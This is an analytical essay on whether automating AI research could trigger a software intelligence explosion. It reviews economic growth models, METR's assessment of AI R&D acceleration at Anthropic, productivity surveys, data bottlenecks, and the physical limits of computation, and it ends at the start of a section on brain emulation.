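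In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for the uncertain quantities many times over and counting the outcomes. They let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, and placed the ceiling on software efficiency between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, with better chips and better software both contributing.

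Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. They are right, because the range for r extends so far on both sides of 1 that the odds mostly reflect how they spread their uncertainty. The gap between 60 and 20 per cent is more informative, because it suggests that even people who take the explosion seriously think it is more likely to end after a burst than to continue indefinitely.

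The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Smith (2026) summarises their November 2026 analysis in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had cost more research spending than the one before. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

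Garicano and Imas's finding is evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2, which makes β 0.83. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 78 per cent more research than the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the previous one. With λ at 1, the growing difficulty of research prevents an explosion only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the one before. The size of β relative to λ is still in dispute.

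These estimates share some weaknesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that most of them measure training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system of a given quality. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on inference efficiency, or how little it takes to run one. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. Economists have also validated this type of model against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that the data on progress are often averages over several years, which can hide a jump such as the arrival of reasoning models.

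The same 2026 paper raises a more important problem. During the years the data cover, AI companies increased their computing power about as steadily as their staff. If researchers made their discoveries mainly because they could run more and larger experiments, then the estimates attribute to people progress that chips made possible. An r of 1.25 would then be weak evidence of what extra researchers could do without extra chips.

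### Can researchers replace computing power?

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Whether this stops the self-improvement loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 per cent. If σ is high, a company can hire cleverer people and run fewer tests when chips are expensive, but if σ is near zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power and can do no useful work without it.

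In a standard production function that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand while computing power stays the same raises effective research input 266-fold if σ is 2 and 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, research input less than doubles, however many researchers are added.

The threshold for an explosion depends on σ. When σ is above 1, an explosion in the long run still requires r to exceed 1. When σ is below 1, effective research input hits a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so software progress slows however high r is. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research must exceed 1. The economist Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. If those amounts reflect the true shares, labour's share is 41 per cent, and r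 would have to be above 2.4.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses similar figures. It puts the yearly growth of AI companies' computing power at 1.3 on a logarithmic scale, the growth of their research labour at 0.85 and the growth of software efficiency at 1.1. It gives computing power a weight of two thirds, so total research input has grown by about 1.15 a year and r is 0.96. In a software-only explosion the number of chips doesn't increase, so only the labour third of the input can grow, and the effective returns fall to about 0.32. The loop would have to be three times as strong to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that it would have to be five to ten times as strong.

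The result of 0.32 assumes that σ is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, tries to measure σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as the relative cost of the two changed. When the paper counted all research computing alike, σ came out above 1, which means researchers could replace chips. But σ came out below 1, making chips a hard limit, when it counted how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could afford.

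Both results come from the same companies in the same decade. Computation became far cheaper over that decade, and companies bought enormous amounts of it per researcher, so it looks as if computation easily substitutes for researchers. But the largest models also became much larger, so a company with a thousand times the computing power could not run anything like a thousand times as many full-scale experiments. Data of the same kind from more companies and more years won't resolve the disagreement, because it is about whether an experiment has to be run at full scale.

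If small experiments are a good guide to large systems, better software supplies more AI researchers and also lets each of them run more tests on the same chips, since each test needs less computation. The supply of chips then hardly limits progress. But if ideas can only be tested in a model that fills a data centre, a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of tests a year, and more efficient software improves the models but doesn't allow more tests. AI researchers with good judgement could still choose their tests more wisely, but there must be some limit to how much a laboratory can learn from each one.

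Experiments on laboratories could narrow this down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their output. It also proposes measuring how much of the apparent progress in software came from better training data. Randomizing the budgets would separate the effect of computing power from other factors that are confounded with it in the historical record, although people, not AI systems, would still be doing the research.

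Whitfill adds that σ may change over time. It might be above 1 at first, while AI researchers have plenty of neglected ideas and tests that need few resources, and drop below 1 later. In that case, an explosion would start and later stop. Nobody could use data from its early stages to predict how far it would go. It could leave AI systems well above human level or only somewhat better than before.

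### Weak links in the whole economy

An intelligence explosion inside AI companies wouldn't automatically speed up everything else. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a study of AI and growth that both sides of the later debate draw on. They include a single equation for self-improving technology, similar to the one above, in which growth can reach infinity at a finite date. They also explain why this might not happen. If the economy needs many different tasks, and none can easily replace another, growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

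If AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour process instantaneous, the remaining hour becomes a bottleneck, and the process is only ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, AI would also have to eliminate nine tenths of that hour. Most of the speedup therefore comes at the very end, as AI takes over the last few human tasks.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies this reasoning to an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because opinion pieces can't replace buildings. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so by the same arithmetic an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2 per cent richer if nothing else changed. The gain could be larger, because unlimited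 software could also automate other tasks or speed up research. Still, the arithmetic explains how economists can see AI systems write most of a company's code and expect little change in national income for a while.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and quantify them using American data. They find that within a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

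Their simulations produce a wide range of outcomes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) highlights results in which AI makes output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, fast enough to double the economy in under six years. Weak links can thus delay an explosion for a lifetime or hardly at all, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

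Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the past, if AI eventually automated nearly all of the links. He adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner while delaying its benefits. A system that is superhuman only at software could let someone attack the financial system, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

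Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, distinguish more sharply between AI's capabilities and its economic effects. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they call economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable expectation. They note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in a scenario labelled extreme. Two months later, Imas and Garicano were sceptical about self-improvement. That is compatible with the earlier view, because capabilities can grow rapidly for years while companies pay more and more for each improvement.

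If Moll and Imas are right, national income is a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion. A singularity in Chalmers's core sense could take place in a few data centres while economic growth stayed at 4 per cent. It would not be a singularity in the loose sense, at least at first, because that requires both discovery and production to speed up across many fields.

### Models that still explode

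Several economists accept diminishing returns and bottlenecks but still derive explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek review the theory and find that the most reliable route is automating all the work of production, including the building of more machines, which can happen without self-improvement. If machines did all this work, output would no longer depend on the number of people, and growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. The main obstacle to this route is robotics, and r for AI software hardly matters.

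In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine feedback loops that other models treat separately. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

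Software and chip research can produce an explosion together even when neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both, and the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of the software multiplied by the power of the chips. Each kind of progress then benefits from researchers that the other supplies, and an explosion happens if the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.8 for software and 0.3 for chips, either kind of progress would fade by itself, but the sum is 1.1, so the two together would explode. The estimates of r for software alone, which are close to the threshold, may therefore understate the chance of an explosion in which chips improve too. Such an explosion would be slower to start, because companies have to build factories before better chip designs are of any use.

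In the group's simulation, a singularity follows within six years when AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The group calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, mentions one such trend, that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. The result is more a demonstration that modest automation outside software can be enough than a forecast. The six years start when software research is fully automated, which has not happened yet.

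Davidson and colleagues also argue that weak links don't prevent the explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Their logic is correct, as the ten-hour process shows. One remaining hour limits the speed-up to ten times, but the limit doubles when that hour shrinks to thirty minutes and doubles again at fifteen. A bottleneck that keeps shrinking slows growth without setting a final ceiling. The sceptic therefore has to claim that some essential tasks will remain unautomated for a very long time, either because machines can't do them or because people insist that a human do them.

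In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025) argue that the benefits of extra intelligence saturate, because intelligence is only useful in combination with physical work. They look for a middle way between economic models that treat AI as ordinary capital, and so predict slow change, and projections that apply AI's scaling trends to the whole economy, and so predict an explosion. Their conclusion would weaken if AI soon made robots as cheap and versatile as software.

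Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out recursive self-improvement and gives too little room to directed innovation, meaning research that goes where it pays best. When one task slows the whole economy, improving it becomes very valuable, so companies have strong reason to aim their best AI systems at it. History only partly supports this argument, since high prices in construction and medical care have drawn plenty of effort without making either cheap. But AI systems that could do research in any field would be a new kind of effort.

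Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts a growth rate of at least 30 per cent by 2040, more than twice that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes much of the gap to different assumptions about how early automation happens. Growth is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose machines do their tasks at almost no cost, so that only the tasks left to people limit output. That limit rises by 3.5 per cent a year if the share of tasks left to people halves every twenty years, and by 41 per cent a year if it halves every two.

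## Measurements of AI's part in AI research

The estimates behind the growth models come from years when people did the research. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of it for researchers to look for the feedback loop directly. To do this, researchers must measure how much faster AI now improves, then work out how much of the speedup AI caused. The second step is much harder, because AI companies also hired people, bought chips and changed their methods over the same months.

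### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

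The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its statistical method, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, places models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty. It can therefore score a model that took only some of the tests, so a chatbot from 2023 can appear on the same graph as a model from 2026. A straight line on this graph represents exponential growth. By Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam quotes, a model that scores five points higher on the public index can do coding tasks roughly twice as long. If the line becomes twice as steep, task length doubles in half the time.

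Anthropic's score began to rise faster around October 2025. METR estimates that it has since grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. The data include three models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Without these models, the data could be explained by a single jump at the arrival of Claude Mythos, with growth at the old pace before and after, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

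Anthropic has been training its models on more and more computing power, but it was also doing so while the line was less steep, so training computation could explain the steeper line only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, though outsiders have to take this on trust. METR's statement also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warned that past estimates may credit researchers with progress that extra chips made possible, and the same mistake is possible when the researchers are AI systems.

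METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The pace is now 1.9 times the old one, and 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and they expect automated AI researchers in 2027 because of it.

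Only some of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent is public. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found more informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

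Even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret. METR's team disagreed about it, and Anthropic refused a few of the team's requests for data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) highlights a line from the published interviews in which one Anthropic researcher prefers an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

METR's judgement still deserves some weight. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free access to their models. Anthropic, which has seen all the data, has come to a similar view. The company had promised stronger security and closer monitoring by the time AI doubled its rate of progress, and in August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a factor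 of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a later filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold. A company about to sell shares may want to appear to be speeding up, but this admission also commits it to expensive precautions.

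### Other readings of the same graph

Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the fitted line includes such a jump, the slope afterwards is only about 1.4 times the earlier one, according to 80,000 Hours. dprkay, a pseudonymous commenter, refitted METR's published graph in several ways. Including a jump at Mythos gave a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and starting the faster slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the evidence that Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't assess the unpublished evidence. The public data support a pace between 1.4 and 2 times the earlier one, and a jump alone doesn't fit them.

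Another objection is that the 1.9 may be right but have a different cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This was roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that this earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models showed none at the time. Each company's progress sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they weren't good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from the same change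 in training methods, a year later.

Other evidence fits this reading. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing industry-wide trend, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up. METR itself lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and 80,000 Hours reports that he came away convinced.

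The two explanations imply different trends. A better training method makes the line steeper once, after which it stays straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the progress, each better model should make the line steeper again. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, but one year of noisy scores isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them. Scores can also miss real progress. Improvement on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

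### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have made researchers far more than twice as productive if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

AI progress comes from training computation and better software, and AI has sped up only the software. For overall progress to become twice as fast, software must advance three times as fast as before if it supplied half of the old progress, or two and a half times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for software progress of two to three times the old rate, which takes four to nine times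 the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate for today to about ten times the labour.

The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The new figure is similar to Cotra's, but a randomized trial suggests that people judge their own productivity badly, which makes the similarity weaker evidence.

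METR ran that trial in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

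The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. They also knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. METR (2025) later helped run a hackathon with more than 100 coders to collect data on projects started from scratch. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but their actual speed was 0.84 times what it was without AI, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's figure from 12 to 8, which is still very large, but nobody knows whether the error is the same size at a different company with far better models.

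Surveys have other weaknesses. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour. By that standard, Redwood thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

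Counting lines of code doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader commenting on an analysis by Kwa gave one reason why. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, even instantaneous coding would only double what they finish, because the other work would still take as long. Eight times the code therefore means either that much of it adds little, or that producing code quickly can partly replace thought. As an example of such replacement, one researcher told METR that people now find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas to see which ones work.

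Tests of the models themselves are easier to interpret but narrower. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show that the models are good at one part of AI research, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

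### OpenAI's task data and Naam's estimate

OpenAI has published data on how often its models complete research tasks without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam reports that the models succeeded alone 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam also compares the task length at which the models succeed 80 per cent of the time with figures from other sources.

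| Tasks and model | Task length at 80 per cent success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research tasks, January to July 2026 | about 15 minutes |
| METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| Estimate from Epoch's index, GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 hours |
| Estimate from Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra | about 11 hours |

Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest, but grants that the two involve different tasks. July's results were also close to the average for the whole period, which is surprising if the models were improving quickly at this work. Researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the models improved, which would hold the success rate down.

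These data are consistent with METR's doubling. If a model does most of a week's project but needs a few corrections, OpenAI's measure doesn't count it as autonomous success, even though the project still finishes early. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly through this kind of assistance. But the data do count against a loop that runs without people. An eight-hour task contains 32 quarter-hours, and a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would complete the task less than once in a thousand attempts.

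Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's research and development tasks, but Naam found none that it completed autonomously. 80,000 Hours reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from end to end, up from almost none earlier in the year. People still supervised that work, so the two accounts are compatible.

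Naam relied partly on these data in estimating that the self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The other grounds, according to a summary by Noahpinion, the blog that published the essay in September 2026, are that each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, that further progress takes exponentially more computing power and money, and that Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

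A loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large. In the simplest version of Naam's claim, each improvement now leads to another only 10 to 20 per cent as large, so an initial gain of 10 per cent would grow to a total of between 11 and 12.5 per cent and then stop. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but doubts that the process will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

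The cost of AI assistance gives some support to the point about money. According to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's published graph, a researcher in the top tenth of users was spending $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, the spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

METR's report, published two months after Naam's essay, is the most important response to it. The report undermines the claim that progress was not accelerating, at least at Anthropic. METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data and new ideas, and found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it revised its assessment several times as more information came in. But a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still double the pace of progress once, as AI spreads from a few research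 tasks to nearly all of them. Only a pace that keeps rising after that would show that Naam's estimate is too low.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI's weakness at research could disappear as suddenly as its weakness at mathematics did. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel argues that AI overtakes the best humans within a few years in any field where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, and that it also rewards persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring subjects. Once AI matches the best researchers, each automated researcher would work day and night at ten times a person's speed, doing roughly 50 times as much work a week.

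Some AI research is as easy to check as a mathematical proof. A computer can easily test whether training code runs faster, and Anthropic's models improved enormously at speeding up such code within a year. But checking whether a new method works in a very large model may require training that model, whereas a proof checker can test a proof with very little computation. Fifty times as much work would therefore bring roughly fifty times as much progress only if results from small experiments usually hold in large systems, which is still disputed.

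A shortage of data could also slow the loop. In mathematics, a model can invent problems, keep those whose answers it can verify and train on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the dispute over whether this works in other fields. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills that nobody has fully written down, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed suspects that AI companies would need months of recordings before they could start learning from them, and that their first attempt would fail. Delays like these could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

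Peter McIntyre already runs into this limit at Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. Some of these environments are used to train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Building them requires experts in attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited.

Tom Davidson replies that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people manage it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's self-driving cars needed. An AI system that learned as efficiently could learn a new field from few examples. Companies also have plenty of money to spend on the problem, and already pay billions of dollars a year for outside data. Davidson's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover it soon.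 Reed thinks that inventing new paradigms is the kind of work they would be worst at.

Patel shares some of the sceptics' doubts. He suspects, as quoted in Transformer, that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field they are to master. This is consistent with his argument about mathematics if AI research is easier to check than most other work. AI could then improve very quickly at writing and testing software, while the data it needs to run a chip factory would take years to collect.

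## Engineering estimates: computers, brain emulation and human enhancement

An AI system that improves itself still needs hardware and energy. Physics sets limits, which no future technology can exceed, on how much computation a given amount of energy or matter can support. Shortages of electricity, chips and memory are temporary, because companies can produce more, but they could slow progress for years.

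### How much computation physics allows

The best-known limit on computation comes from the heat released by erasing information. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts (20 joules a second). A computer using the same power at room temperature could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

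Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Flipping a bit destroys none, because flipping it again restores the original value. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps.

Reversible computers would still face a speed limit, which the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If a one-kilogram computer could put all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) into computing, it would perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total.

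Lloyd warns that engineers may never get near this figure, because in a real computer almost all the energy stays in the mass of the parts, and the machine uses billions of electrons to store a single bit. But the bound still means that steady doubling must end. A kilogram of hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second is 119 doublings below it, so at one doubling every two years, growth would have to stop within about 240 years.

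### How much computation the brain does

Whether these ceilings leave room above the human level depends on how much computation it takes to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated this mainly by counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling one signal might take 1 to 100 arithmetic operations. Multiplying these figures gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, close to the range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ that Bostrom used to estimate the computation needed for an ancestor-simulation. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

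The estimate could be too high or too low. Counting parts can exaggerate what a machine does. Carlsmith points out that someone who didn't understand a V100 graphics chip might assume one operation per transistor per clock tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, when the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. On the other hand, neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells use so much computation that scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations a second. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence because nobody knows whether the networks need to be so large.

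The AI researcher Tim Dettmers gave a much higher estimate in a blog post, which *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* disputes. He put the brain at 10²¹ operations a second or more and concluded that computers would not match it this century. Even if his estimate for the brain is right, his forecast for hardware was far too pessimistic. The first 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster have a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second, so ten clusters of that size would supply the 10²¹.

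One of those chips, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for an entire brain. It draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as the brain. An arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If we assume it erases 1,000, the H100 uses about 240,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires. A computer at that limit could perform 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the brain's 20 watts, 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate and 70 times the top of his main range. Reversible computing could use even less energy per operation.

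Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later studied the brain, argued that such limits rule out a singularity. Because computers can only get so big and fast, a self-improving system would only reach the same end point a little sooner. This is a good argument against a singularity in the strict sense. But an intelligence explosion needs only a ceiling far above the human level, as Chalmers replies, and the figures for energy and speed support him. Hawkins also concedes a lot by saying "a little sooner", because if machines reached the ceiling in a decade instead of several centuries, the change would amount to a singularity for the people living through it.

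Intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power, however. If each doubling of computing power improves performance by only a fixed step, as Neil Thompson's results suggest, a 7,000-fold increase gives just 13 steps. But a data centre can use far more power than a brain's 20 watts. At 100 megawatts, it uses as much as five million brains, which adds another 22 steps.

Some limits have nothing to do with hardware. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that computers have solved checkers, so more intelligence can't improve their play. He also describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. This example shows how one method of improvement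 runs out, but not that a system able to invent new methods would run out of those too.

### Electricity, chips and memory

For the next decade or two, the supply of hardware matters much more than the laws of physics. Data centres can be built quickly. xAI says it built the first version of Colossus in 122 days. Supplying the chips and electricity they need takes longer. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020, and mass production there began only in late 2024. New power stations and transmission lines commonly take several years, and sometimes more than a decade.

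These delays would make recent growth hard to sustain. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that data centres' electricity use would slightly more than double between 2024 and 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. That projection may well be too low, and newer chips do more work per watt, but chips would have to become hundreds of times more efficient to make up the difference. Growth in computing power will therefore most likely slow before long, though METR foresaw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic within a year.

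Memory has lagged behind processors for decades. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can read from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data with one another 1.4-fold. At those rates, over ten years processors become about 243 times faster, memory 10 times and connections between chips 5 times. Processors waste much of their extra speed if they have to wait for data, so counts of operations per second overstate what new hardware can do.

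None of this would prevent an explosion in software alone, but it would delay one that also needs better chips, unless existing factories could be adapted to make them.

### Emulating a brain

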